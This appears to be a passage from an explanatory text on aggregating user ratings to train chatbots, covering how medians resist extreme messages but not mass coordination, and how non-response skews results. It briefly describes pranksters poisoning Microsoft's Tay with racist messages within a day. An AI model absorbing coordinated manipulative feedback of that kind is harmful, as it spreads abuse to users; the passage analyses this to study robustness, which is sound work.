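Ordinary users have less at stake in any one rating, but they can act together. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and within 24 hours a group of pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the pranksters sent extreme messages and sent a great many of them. Limiting the influence of each message, as a median does, protects against extreme messages but not against large numbers of them.

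A group can shift the result without anyone lying. Suppose that 100 users want answers of length 0.3 and another 100 want 0.7, but only 20 of the first group and 60 of the second respond. The average of the responses is 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the median is 0.7. A strategyproof rule gives the people who respond no reason to lie, but it can't correct for those who don't respond. To correct for them, developers would need to know how many users belong to each group, or ask a random sample and persuade nearly all of them to answer.
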